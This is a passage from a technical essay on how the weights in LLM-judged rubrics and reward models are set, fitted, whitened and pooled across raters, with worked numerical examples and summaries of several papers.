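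Swing weighting is a method of asking for weights that accounts for each criterion's range. An interviewer asks a designer to imagine an answer that is as bad as possible on every criterion, so it is inaccurate and has no caveats or detail. The designer picks the criterion they would most like to swing from worst to best, and that swing gets 100 points. They then rate the other swings relative to it. If accuracy gets 100, caveats 60 and detail 40, dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are equivalent to 5, 3 and 2 on a scale that sums to 10.

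The designer can also check what these ratings imply. Because 60 and 40 add up to 100, a bare but accurate answer ties with a wrong one that has caveats and detail, as in the first section. If the designer finds that absurd, they have to change the ratings or abandon the weighted sum.

People asked to weight criteria tend to neglect each criterion's range. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that when people rated importance directly, their weights didn't respond to the range at all. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* (2009) reports such results on an index where 1 means full adjustment. Von Nitzsch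 and Weber's results average 0.34, and Fischer's range from 0.12 to 0.78.

Telling people to take the ranges into account doesn't seem to fix this. When Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) did so in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, people still failed to adjust their weights properly. A charitable explanation is that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when the available options change. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on such an intuitive range were no better than weights for other ranges.

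Physicians gave each HealthBench criterion a number of points, which looks more like a direct importance rating than a swing weight. The difference matters less for yes-or-no criteria, because their range always runs from unmet to met. It still matters, though, because an answer that fails "includes the caveats a patient needs" may lack one caveat or all of them.

Fitted weights may be somewhat less biased, since Von Nitzsch and Weber found a smaller bias with a regression procedure than when people stated ratios of importance directly. But weights still depend on how people are asked. In Fischer's experiments, trade-off judgments gave the most important attribute more weight than direct ratings or swing weights did. Choosing between two responses resembles a trade-off judgment, so fitted weights might give the top criterion more weight than the designers' stated weights do, even if raters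 and designers have the same priorities.

### How the judge changes a weight

Suppose the designers want accuracy and caveats to count equally, so they give them equal weights, and the judge scores each criterion with the probability that the answer meets it. Accurate answers average 0.95 on accuracy and inaccurate ones average 0.05, a gap of 0.9. Answers with caveats average 0.65 on the caveat criterion and those without average 0.35, a gap of 0.3. Making an answer accurate therefore raises its expected total three times as much as adding caveats does, even though the weights are equal.

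The imbalance could easily favor caveats instead. A judge can see whether an answer contains caveats, but may lack the medical knowledge to tell whether it is accurate. If the gap is 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for caveats, written weights of 5 and 3 become effective weights of 1.5 and 2.7, so caveats matter more than accuracy.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this gap the reward gain, $\Delta_k$. They write the judge's score for criterion $k$ as

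$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $Y_k$ is 1 if the response truly meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, $a_k$ is the average score of responses that don't meet it, and $\varepsilon_k$ is whatever remains. The effective weight is then $w_k\Delta_k$. With the small open model Mistral-7B as judge, on a dataset called PointRubric that has a correct label for every criterion, the gaps in the probability scores averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Some of that variation is probably chance, because Fan and colleagues calculate each gap from the responses to a single prompt.

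They then split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, an average gap of $\bar\Delta$, and $S_i$ for the number of criteria that response $i$ truly meets,

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{noise}}$$

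The base part favours the response that meets more criteria, which Fan and colleagues define as the better one. The imbalance part favours whichever response meets the criteria with large gaps.

For example, the gaps could be 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 each for caveats and detail, so the average is 0.5. One answer is wrong but has caveats and detail, and the other is accurate but has neither. The base part is 0.5/3 = 0.17 in favour of the wrong answer, because it meets two criteria instead of one. The imbalance part is (−0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4)/3 = −0.27. Without noise, the total is −0.10, so the accurate answer wins.

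This is a ranking error under Fan and colleagues' definition, though the designers of a medical assistant would welcome it. Uneven gaps do harm only when they favour less important criteria. In the PointRubric data, Mistral-7B's raw scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

### Why equalising the gaps backfires

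Rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling each criterion so that responses that fail it average 0 and responses that meet it average 1. They used the correct labels, which developers wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B's raw scores on PointRubric, the share of prompts for which the judge's totals put all the responses in the correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. For a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on a harder set with 16 criteria per prompt, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%. Rankings from probability scores also got worse in all four combinations of judge and dataset, while those from yes-or-no verdicts barely changed.

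The rescaling fails because it also divides the noise by the gap. If a judge's scores for two criteria both have noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, dividing by a gap of 0.9 gives 0.22, and dividing by a gap of 0.3 gives 0.67. The criterion with the smaller gap, which the judge can barely assess, now contributes three times as much noise as the other. A small gap often indicates that the score contains little information, and in that case it makes sense for the criterion to have less influence than its importance would suggest. Fan and colleagues' own remedy is to leave the gaps uneven and clip extreme scores.

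The judge's errors also affect the fitted weights. In the earlier worked example, raters chose the accurate answer 90 times in 100, which gave accuracy a weight of 2.20. Suppose the judge identifies the accurate answer in only 75% of these pairs and picks the wrong one in the rest, with errors unrelated to the raters' choices. The answer the judge calls accurate then wins 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and the fitted weight drops to $\ln(70/30) = 0.85$.

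A criterion can have a low fitted weight because people are indifferent to it or because the judge is bad at scoring it, and you can't tell which from the weight alone. Changing the judge can therefore change the weight on accuracy even if the raters care about accuracy exactly as much as before. This may partly explain why Go and colleagues' weights changed so much when they changed the judge.

A criterion also has little influence if the responses rarely differ on it. If 98% of answers are accurate, the accuracy score has a standard deviation of 0.14, and its weight of 5 contributes 0.7 to the spread of the totals. If half the answers are detailed, the detail score has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its weight of 2 contributes 1.0. Detail then decides more comparisons than accuracy does, although an inaccurate answer still loses all 5 points. Because the mix of answers changes during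 training, effective weights can change a lot even if nobody edits the written ones.

### Counting the same thing twice

A rubric might have four equally weighted criteria: the answer is accurate, is detailed, is thorough, and covers the topic in depth. The judge will nearly always give the last three the same verdict, so in effect they are one criterion that counts three times as much as accuracy, though nobody decided that it should. Asking people for the weights may not fix this, since experiments in decision analysis have found that people give an objective more total weight when it is split into more criteria.

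Fitting the weights mostly avoids double counting. As with accuracy and citations earlier, the choices determine the sum of the weights on near-copies, so three copies share roughly the weight that one would have had, although a ridge penalty shrinks their total slightly less than it would shrink the weight on one. Double counting is mainly a problem when the weights are equal or when somebody assigns them one criterion at a time.

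Partial overlap has a milder effect. Suppose we standardise the scores so that each has a variance of 1, and write $\rho_{jk}$ for the correlation between criteria $j$ and $k$. The covariance between the total and criterion $k$ is then

$$w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}$$

If accuracy and detail have a correlation of 0.8 and caveats are independent of both, weights of 5 for accuracy, 3 for caveats and 2 for detail give covariances with the total score of 6.6, 3 and 6, respectively. Detail has the smallest weight, yet its covariance with the total is almost as large as accuracy's. These covariances describe existing answers, but a policy that adds detail to an answer without changing anything else still gains only 2 points per standard deviation.

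### Whitening

Whitening removes correlations between the scores before we apply the weights. Let $s$ be the list of standardised scores and $\Sigma$ their correlation matrix. We want a matrix $W$ such that the new scores $z = Ws$ are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The covariance of $Ws$ is $W\Sigma W^\top$, so we need $W\Sigma W^\top = I$.

Many matrices satisfy this, because rotating uncorrelated scores of equal variance leaves them uncorrelated. The usual choice is the symmetric one, $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, which keeps each new score as close as possible to its original criterion. Since $s = \Sigma^{1/2}z$, an ordinary weighted sum is

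$$w^\top s = (\Sigma^{1/2}w)^\top z$$

An ordinary sum thus gives the uncorrelated scores the weights $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ instead of $w$. To give them the weights $w$, we use $w^\top z$, which is the same as putting weights of $v = \Sigma^{-1/2}w$ on the original scores. For two criteria with weights $a \geq b$ and correlation $\rho$, this works out as

$$v_1 = m + h, \qquad v_2 = m - h, \qquad \text{where } m = \frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}} \text{ and } h = \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

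With equal weights of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, both criteria get a weight of 0.75, as in the first section. But with the intended weights of 5 for accuracy and 2 for detail, accuracy gets 5.96 and detail gets −0.75. The policy would then lose reward for adding detail, even though the designers wanted to reward it somewhat.

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that the smaller weight turns negative exactly when

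$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

which is 0.69 for weights of 5 and 2. With equal weights, this never happens.

Whitening doesn't fully remove double counting either. If the three near-copies in the four-criterion rubric have correlations of 0.95 with each other and none with accuracy, whitening reduces each of their weights from 1 to 0.59, but together they still have 64% of the total weight, down from 75%. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ instead of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ would reduce their share to about half, but it is also more likely to produce negative weights.

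### Two tests of whitening

Shen and colleagues whiten equal weights, so sign reversal between a pair of criteria isn't a concern. Their method has a language model propose ever finer criteria and stops after a set number of rejected proposals. When they raised that number from 15 to 20, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened ones. This would be expected if the extra criteria mostly repeated existing ones. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 350 pairs and the pattern at other settings was erratic.

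They also used the weights in training and scored the resulting models on BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant skills. A model trained from Qwen3-4B scored 82.8% with whitened weights, 81.3% with equal weights and 80.6% with weights from a language model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 71.1%, 68.6% and 68.0%, in the same order. The language model's weights had been more accurate than equal weights at picking the better of two fixed responses, but they did slightly worse as a training reward.

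Shen and colleagues' theory concerns correlations between the criteria's errors, but they estimate correlations from unlabelled scores. Those scores also agree when several criteria correctly recognise a good answer, so whitening can reduce the weight of criteria that agree because they are correct.

Olaleye and colleagues tested whitening with unequal weights. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using automatic rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure, and compared whitening with GDPO, which standardises each reward among the responses to one prompt before adding the rewards up. Their results are evidence about hand-set weights on programmed rewards, not about a judged rubric.

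With three rewards, whitening gave a 3.8% higher training reward than GDPO and was ahead in all seven runs. But its accuracy on new prompts was 0.438, against 0.446 for GDPO, a difference that could be due to chance. With four rewards, its training reward was 3.9% higher, but its accuracy on new prompts was about 0.03 lower in the two runs evaluated. The whitened method also standardises rewards over the whole batch instead of within each prompt, and nobody has tested the two changes separately with three or four rewards.

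In a second experiment, on school mathematics problems, the researchers gave correct answers a weight of 1.0 and correct formatting a weight of 0.3. A response could earn the format reward only if its answer was correct, so early in training the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. After whitening, the weights were 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for formatting. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training with whitening, while under GDPO it rose to 0.86. Accuracy was also lower with whitening, at 0.81 compared with 0.86 under GDPO.

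Both rewards measured what they were meant to measure, so the damage came entirely from how the method combined them. Olaleye and colleagues ran no tests with safety rewards, but they advise against whitening one unless something prevents its weight from becoming negative. That seems right, since whitening could easily turn a safety criterion's modest weight negative.

### Correlations worth keeping

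Two criteria can be correlated because they describe the same merit or because good answers tend to have both merits. "Is detailed" and "is thorough" describe the same merit. "Names the right drug" and "gives the right dose" are separate merits that competent answers tend to share, and a patient needs both. Whitening treats the two cases identically because it uses only the correlation.

Olaleye and colleagues argue that if a weight is meant to represent the value of the reward itself, correlation calls for no correction. Whitening is appropriate only if the weights are meant for the uncorrelated parts, which are harder for a stakeholder to picture. For example, few people could say how much they value the part of "gives the right dose" that "names the right drug" doesn't predict.

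Swing weighting is a better way to tell whether two correlated criteria are redundant. The designer considers an answer that already meets one criterion and judges how much better it would be if it also met the other. If the answer is already thorough, the designer will probably say that making it detailed as well would hardly improve it, and one of the two criteria can be dropped. If the answer already names the right drug, adding the dose would still improve it a great deal. This takes a few minutes per pair of criteria, which is feasible for the pairs with the highest correlations.

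*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixes the assigned weights with weights calculated from the current responses. A criterion's calculated weight is higher if the responses differ a lot on it and lower if it is correlated with other criteria. Qwen3-8B trained with this reward averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation, compared with 60.2 when trained with the assigned weights alone. A version based on how evenly the responses' results were distributed, which ignored correlations, averaged 61.5.

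The same model judged responses in training and in the benchmarks, so some of this gain may reflect that model's scoring tendencies. The calculated weights also have little to do with how important a criterion is. If every current response avoids dangerous doses, the criterion that checks for them gets a calculated weight of zero, and only its assigned weight keeps it in the reward.

### Equal, assigned and learned weights

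Fan and colleagues compare all three kinds of weight on the same scores. In PointRubric, hard criteria have an official weight of 3 and soft criteria have a weight of 1. A small network, trained on labelled examples with a hinge loss, produces the learned weights and can give a criterion different weights for different prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which each kind of weight put all the responses in the correct order, with two judges and five ways of treating the scores before adding them.

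| Scores | Mistral: equal | Mistral: official | Mistral: learned | Qwen: equal | Qwen: official | Qwen: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 81.6 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Yes or no | 30.7 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Probability | 74.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Wins against other responses | 70.6 | 70.3 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Clipped | 80.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 82.9 |

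Learned weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten settings, with a median gain of about one point. All ten settings use the same test prompts, which makes this weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be. Judging by the percentages, there are about 520 prompts, so the gain for Mistral's raw scores amounts to two prompts.

The official weights did better than equal ones in four settings, worse in four and the same in two. They had no overall advantage when applied to a judge's imperfect scores, even though the correct order was defined by the benchmark's own totals, which use those same weights of 3 and 1. The learned weights did better, presumably because they could also compensate for the judge's errors. The best weights for recovering a ranking can therefore differ from the weights that define it, so learned weights shouldn't be read as a list of priorities. The experiment also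 doesn't show how well learned weights would match people's preferences, since it involved no human choices.

The small differences are consistent with the psychologist Robyn Dawes's classic case for equal weights, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). For predictions such as how well students would do in graduate school, standardising the relevant predictors and adding them up generally beat expert judgment, and often did about as well on new cases as weights from a regression. The method needs people to choose sensible predictors and to know whether a high or low value of each is good.

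Equal weighting works partly because different weightings often produce similar totals. If our three medical criteria have equal variances and are uncorrelated, totals weighted 5, 3 and 2 have a correlation of 0.94 with equally weighted totals. If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.98. Equal weights also avoid the sampling error in fitted weights. In the earlier example, 100 pairs per criterion were plenty to show that accuracy deserved more weight than detail. With five pairs per criterion, the standard error of the difference would be about as large as the difference itself, and equal weights would be a reasonable choice.

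Dawes's argument is strong when the total only has to rank responses that already exist. It also fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that importance labels made little difference even in training. But it relies on standardising the scores, because equal weights on raw judge scores can act like weights of 3 to 1. It also works poorly for rare and serious faults, because equal weighting would penalise recommending a dangerous dose no more than omitting a detail.

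Equal weights have a further weakness as a training reward. A high correlation between the totals from two weightings holds for typical responses, but a policy can learn to write atypical ones. The bare but accurate answer, which tied with the wrong answer that has caveats and detail, loses to it under equal weights by two criteria to one. If accuracy is hard for the policy and caveats and detail are easy, training will produce more answers of the kind on which the weightings disagree.

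## Weights that vary with the prompt and the person

Caveats belong in an answer about chest pain but make a love poem worse, and a rubric with one fixed set of weights gives them the same weight in both. Suppose raters choose the response with caveats 88% of the time when the prompt is medical and 27% of the time when it asks for a poem. Fitting the two kinds of prompt separately would give caveats a weight of 2 for medical prompts and −1 for poems. If half the pairs come from each kind, the response with caveats wins about 57% of them overall, and a single fit gives a weight of 0.30. A policy trained on that weight would get little reward for including caveats in medical answers and would still get some for adding them to poems.

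Differences between people are harder to deal with than differences between prompts. The prompt is always available when a judge scores a response, so the weights can depend on it. But many datasets don't record who made each choice, and even when they do, somebody has to decide whose preferences the reward should follow.

### A shared bank of criteria

HealthBench avoids the first problem by giving each conversation its own criteria and points. Nobody could fit such weights to preferences, because a criterion that applies to one prompt appears in only a handful of comparisons. Sun and colleagues' method, Support Vector Rubrics, therefore shares one bank of criteria across prompts and learns which few to use for each.

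The bank of criteria comes from about 36,600 pairs of responses in HelpSteer3. For each pair, the open model GPT-OSS-120B receives both responses, along with which one people preferred, and proposes two to six criteria that the preferred response meets better. Merging near-duplicates and dropping criteria that have little effect leaves 1,024.

A judge then compares two responses on each criterion. The result, $z_i$, is 1 if only response A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if they tie, plus or minus 0.25 for whichever response the judge thinks is better on that criterion. The gap between the two rewards is

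$$F(x, A, B) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a non-negative weight that is the same for all prompts, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the share that the selector gives criterion $i$ for prompt $x$. The selector is a small neural network whose input is the words and two-word phrases in the prompt. The shares add up to 1, and most are exactly zero.

If caveats had a shared weight of 4, their weight would be 2 on a medical prompt where their share is 0.5, and 0 on a poem where their share is 0. It could never reach the −1 that the poetry raters' choices imply, because neither the shared weight nor the share can be negative. To penalize caveats, the bank would need a separate criterion, such as "contains no disclaimers". The shared weight alone also doesn't show how much a criterion counts, since the selector may rarely pick it.

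Sun and colleagues fit the selector and the shared weights together by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + e^{-F(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)})\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,\alpha_i(x)\,\alpha_j(x)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary logistic fit. The second penalizes picking two criteria with similar wording, as measured by $S_{ij}$. This only weakly protects against double counting, because two criteria can mean much the same thing and share no words, as "is thorough" and "covers the topic in depth" do.

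The name comes from support vector machines, which draw a boundary using the cases closest to it. After each fit, the researchers collect the pairs in which the preferred response loses or wins by no more than 0.2. For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B writes a new response meant to look plausible but be substantively worse. The candidate that the current weights separate least clearly from the preferred response goes into the training data, and the model proposes new criteria for the hard cases. The method assumes that the synthetic response is worse.

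Over three rounds, the number of active criteria rose from 19 to 52 to 86, which left more than 90% of the bank inactive.

### How much the weighting contributes

The main test is RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen so that superficial features mislead the judge. GPT-OSS-120B picks the preferred response 55.2% of the time with no rubric and 59.0% with criteria it writes itself. With the learned bank it reaches 82.8%, compared with 83.1% with rubrics that people wrote for each prompt.

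The last two figures differ by three pairs. The learned and human rubrics disagree on 307 pairs, and each is right on about half of them. The bank also works with judges it wasn't trained with, scoring between 77.4% and 82.4% with four other models. But on three broader benchmarks it raises the judge's average only from 87.0% to 87.2%, so the large gain is specific to pairs that are hard for the judge.

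When Sun and colleagues kept the same six criteria per prompt but gave each a weight of 1, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. This drop does not show that learned weights are worth 18.5 points, because the test removes the selector's shares as well as the shared weights, and many of the six criteria were not good choices. The selector usually gives a positive share to only a few criteria. The method fills the remaining places with criteria whose wording differs from those already chosen, and gives each a weight of 1.

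Using only the top-ranked criterion gives 81.5%, so nearly all the accuracy comes from finding one good criterion. Equal weighting probably does so badly because several irrelevant fillers together outweigh the relevant criterion. This is a good reason to choose criteria carefully, but it is little evidence about how precisely to weight criteria that all belong in the rubric.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes a better test of that, using the human-written criteria that come with RubricBench, which are all relevant to their prompts. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge, equal weights score 77.1% and prompt-specific weights score 79.5%. This 2.4-point gain is much closer to the small gains in earlier comparisons.

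Their weights come from a language model's opinion of the criteria instead of from preference data. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 compares every pair of criteria and picks the more important one. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the verdict counts only if both answers agree. The winner should then have $a$ times the loser's weight, where $a$ is a fixed number, and a tie means equal weights. If the model judges accuracy more important than caveats and detail, and caveats more important than detail, the comparisons with $a = 2$ form this matrix:

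$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

No weights match all these ratios, because accuracy would have to be both two and four times as important as detail. The matrix's principal eigenvector gives a compromise of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, which happens to be nearly proportional to our 5, 3 and 2. If too many comparisons conflict, the model receives its earlier answers and makes the comparisons again.

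The researchers chose $a$ and the threshold for retrying separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate their results. They warn that the model may not know enough to rank criteria in specialised fields such as medicine.

Yang and colleagues trained policies with their weights. On BiGGen Bench, Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.2 before training, 61.5 after training with equal weights and 64.8 after training with prompt-specific weights. Qwen3-4B scored 76.8, 77.7 and 79.8 under the same three conditions. This is decent evidence that prompt-specific weights can help in training, at least when language models do the grading.

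Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only how well Support Vector Rubrics picks between two existing responses. Training needs a separate score for each response, and when their judge scored responses separately, accuracy fell to 79.7%.

### Safety and presentation

The learned bank is weakest on safety. It scores 83.8% on RubricBench's safety pairs, compared with 92.5% for the human rubrics, though the percentages imply that there are only about 80 pairs. The results on two larger benchmarks are more worrying because the bank makes the judge less accurate on safety than it is with no rubric. Accuracy falls from 91.4% to 82.8% on RewardBench and from 83.3% to 72.4% on RewardBench 2.

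Sun and colleagues blame the preference data. HelpSteer3 contains few pairs in which one response refuses a request, and only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety, but those 33 account for about a third of all selections on RubricBench. The 159 criteria for code account for only 32 of about 45,700 selections, and the 27 for science and mathematics account for two, although the benchmark covers both areas. If these counts are right, the selector relies mostly on a few general-purpose criteria and does little to match criteria to prompts.

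The bank also favours good presentation. Of the 159 code criteria, 118 concern format, such as whether the code sits in a properly marked block. When one user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the learned rubric scored a neat list of suggestions above a response containing the rewritten text, because the bank had criteria for structure and coherence but none for doing what the user asked. When another user pasted 29 numbers with no explanation, the learned rubric scored a confident but shaky calculation above a question about what the numbers meant.

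The human rubrics gave the correct result in both cases, though they lead to different mistakes. In a story-writing task, the human rubric's result depended on whether the response named a particular breakfast item.

Some of the most heavily weighted criteria seem out of place in a shared bank. One rewards a closing question that keeps the conversation going, which predicts some people's choices, but the designers may not want to encourage it. Another checks for the formula that solves one particular probability problem.

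### Preferences that don't fit a weighted sum

Even with different weights for every prompt, the reward for each prompt is still a weighted sum, but a weighted sum can express vetoes and single-criterion thresholds. With yes-or-no criteria, a large enough weight works as a veto. If nothing should make up for inaccuracy, we can raise the weight on accuracy from 5 to 6, and a wrong answer with caveats and detail will always lose to an accurate one without them. If detail matters only up to a point, we can replace its score from 1 to 10 with the question "is it detailed enough?"

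A weighted sum cannot express a preference in which the value of one criterion depends on another. Suppose caveats improve an accurate answer but are worthless in an inaccurate one. Whatever the weights, the sum adds the same number of points for caveats to both answers. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI handled such preferences by multiplying the probabilities of several statements.

Fitting weights anyway can produce a misleading order of importance. Suppose raters give a 1 to answers that are both accurate and caveated and a 0 to everything else, so accuracy and caveats matter equally. The data contain 100 answers with both, 300 that are accurate but have no caveats, and 100 that have caveats but are wrong. A least-squares fit with no intercept gives accuracy a weight of 0.14 and caveats a weight of 0.43. Accuracy gets the lower weight only because the data contain more accurate answers without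 caveats than wrong answers with them.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that this can happen, and propose a method that assumes much less than a weighted sum does. They require only that the overall rating never falls when a criterion's score rises. Functions with this property are called isotonic, and they include vetoes, thresholds and rules such as "an answer is only as good as its worst feature". If $s_j$ is the list of criterion scores in review $j$ and $y_j$ is the overall rating, the method minimises

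$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(s_j) - y_j\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big(f(s) - g(s)\big)^2$$

where $f$ is any isotonic function, $g$ is a weighted sum plus a constant, and $S$ is the set of score combinations in the data. With $\lambda = 0$ the fit can follow any isotonic pattern. A larger $\lambda$ pulls it towards a weighted sum, and an infinite one makes it exactly linear. The researchers choose $\lambda$ by testing each setting on data they held back.

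If people use a weighted sum, the method's worst-case error is guaranteed to be at most a constant multiple of linear regression's. If they use any other isotonic rule, the error is still guaranteed to shrink to zero as the data grow, provided that every combination of scores has a positive probability of occurring. But the bound on the error shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$ for $d$ criteria, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 8 times as much data with three criteria and about a million times as much with twenty.

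Kitch and Shah also prove that for some isotonic rules, even a model with products of criteria retains a minimum error however much data it has. They describe this as no better than random guessing up to a constant factor, but the constant in their proof is only about 0.00005 on a scale where the largest possible squared error is 1. The main evidence against weighted sums comes from how people behave.

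Kitch and Shah cite interviews about who should receive a kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. They also analysed 75,859 peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference where reviewers score a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4 and give an overall rating out of 10. One more point on a criterion raised the fitted overall rating by about 0.4 when the other scores were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. On held-out data, the model with $\lambda = 0$ did best and the purely linear model did worst.

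In 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews with six criteria, raising the service score from one star to two changed the overall rating a lot when the other scores were average, but raising it from four to five hardly changed it. The isotonic method reduced the squared prediction error only from 0.245 to 0.217, because travellers who give identical criterion scores often give different overall ratings. Kitch and Shah estimate that the part of the error a better function could remove fell from 0.041 to 0.013. So a weighted sum may predict ratings adequately even when it describes poorly what people value.

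Doing the same for a long rubric would be hard. These datasets have few criteria and tens or hundreds of thousands of overall ratings, whereas a preference pair records only which response won, and the guarantees don't cover such comparisons. An isotonic function is also the wrong choice for a criterion such as length, where more is better only up to a point. For most rubrics, it is probably more practical to keep the weighted sum and add a criterion for any combination that matters, such as "accurate and includes the necessary caveats".

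### When raters disagree

Now suppose that 60% of raters like detailed answers and have a weight of +1 on detail, while the other 40% find detail overwhelming and have a weight of −3. In pairs that differ only in detail, the detailed answer wins with probability

$$0.6\,\sigma(1) + 0.4\,\sigma(-3) = 0.439 + 0.019 = 0.458$$

The pooled Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives detail a weight of $\ln(0.458/0.542)$, or about −0.17. The mean weight is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$. Both are negative, although a majority of the group likes detail. The pooled weight is also close to zero, while nobody in the group has a weight near zero.

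How strongly people feel has little effect on the pooled fit, because a rater who hates an answer can only reject it. If the 40% had a weight of −10 instead of −3, the mean would fall to −3.4, but the pooled weight would fall only to −0.25. The mean and the pooled weight can also have opposite signs. With 70% of raters at +1 and 30% at −3, the mean is −0.2 and the pooled weight is +0.10.

The mean may not be the right answer either. A large weight in a Bradley–Terry model can reflect strong feelings or just consistent choices. The raters at −3 may dislike long answers more than the others like them, or they may just have paid more attention. Averaging the weights gives careful raters more influence, which the designers may not want.

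Pooling also makes the weight depend on which pairs the raters see. Suppose everyone has a weight of 2.2 on accuracy. When a detailed but wrong answer is compared with an accurate but sparse one, the detailed answer wins 14% of the time, which implies a weight of +0.39 on detail if the weight on accuracy stays at 2.2. When an accurate and detailed answer is compared with one that is neither, it wins 70% of the time, which implies a weight of −1.35 on detail. The same people with the same preferences can therefore produce a positive or negative weight on detail, depending on the mix of comparisons.

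### Pooling as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat a rater's identity as one kind of hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count when it can give every response its own score and the data cover all pairs equally. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. For preference data, it amounts to the average share of comparisons that a response wins.

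The proof follows from the way the fit works. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score. (The small penalty that the researchers add to guarantee a solution doesn't change this order.)

Raters compare a full answer, a medium one and a brief one. This time, each rater always follows a fixed ranking. From best to worst, the 60% rank the answers full, medium, brief, and the 40% rank them medium, brief, full. The table shows how often each answer wins against the others.

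| Answer | Against full | Against medium | Against brief | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Brief | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

The medium answer comes first, although 60% of raters prefer the full one. That may be a sensible compromise, but it is easily overturned. If we remove the brief answer, which nobody likes best, the full answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The full answer also wins if the 60% falsely rank the medium answer last, which lowers that answer's Borda count to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. It may have little effect on hired raters, but it could matter if an interest group contributes feedback to influence a product.

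A rubric with fitted weights doesn't follow the Borda count exactly, because its criteria limit the scores it can give each response. If the only criterion is detail, scored 0, 1 or 2, the fit to these choices gives it a weight of about +0.58 and ranks the full answer first. A single weight on detail can rank either the full or the brief answer first, but never the medium one. Like the Borda count, the rubric still tends to reflect how often a response wins and neglect how much that matters to each person.

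Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it adds an average of 1.2 units per user. But users prefer the response with the information in only 20% of comparisons, so training makes the assistant less likely to include it.

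Pooling isn't always this harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling ranks responses by their mean value if people's deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This is plausible for random mistakes but not for the Pell Grant example, where people disagree mainly about one kind of response. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

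One method can still detect hidden disagreement by estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. In a test on HH-RLHF, the model was not told which raters had judged helpfulness and which had judged harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

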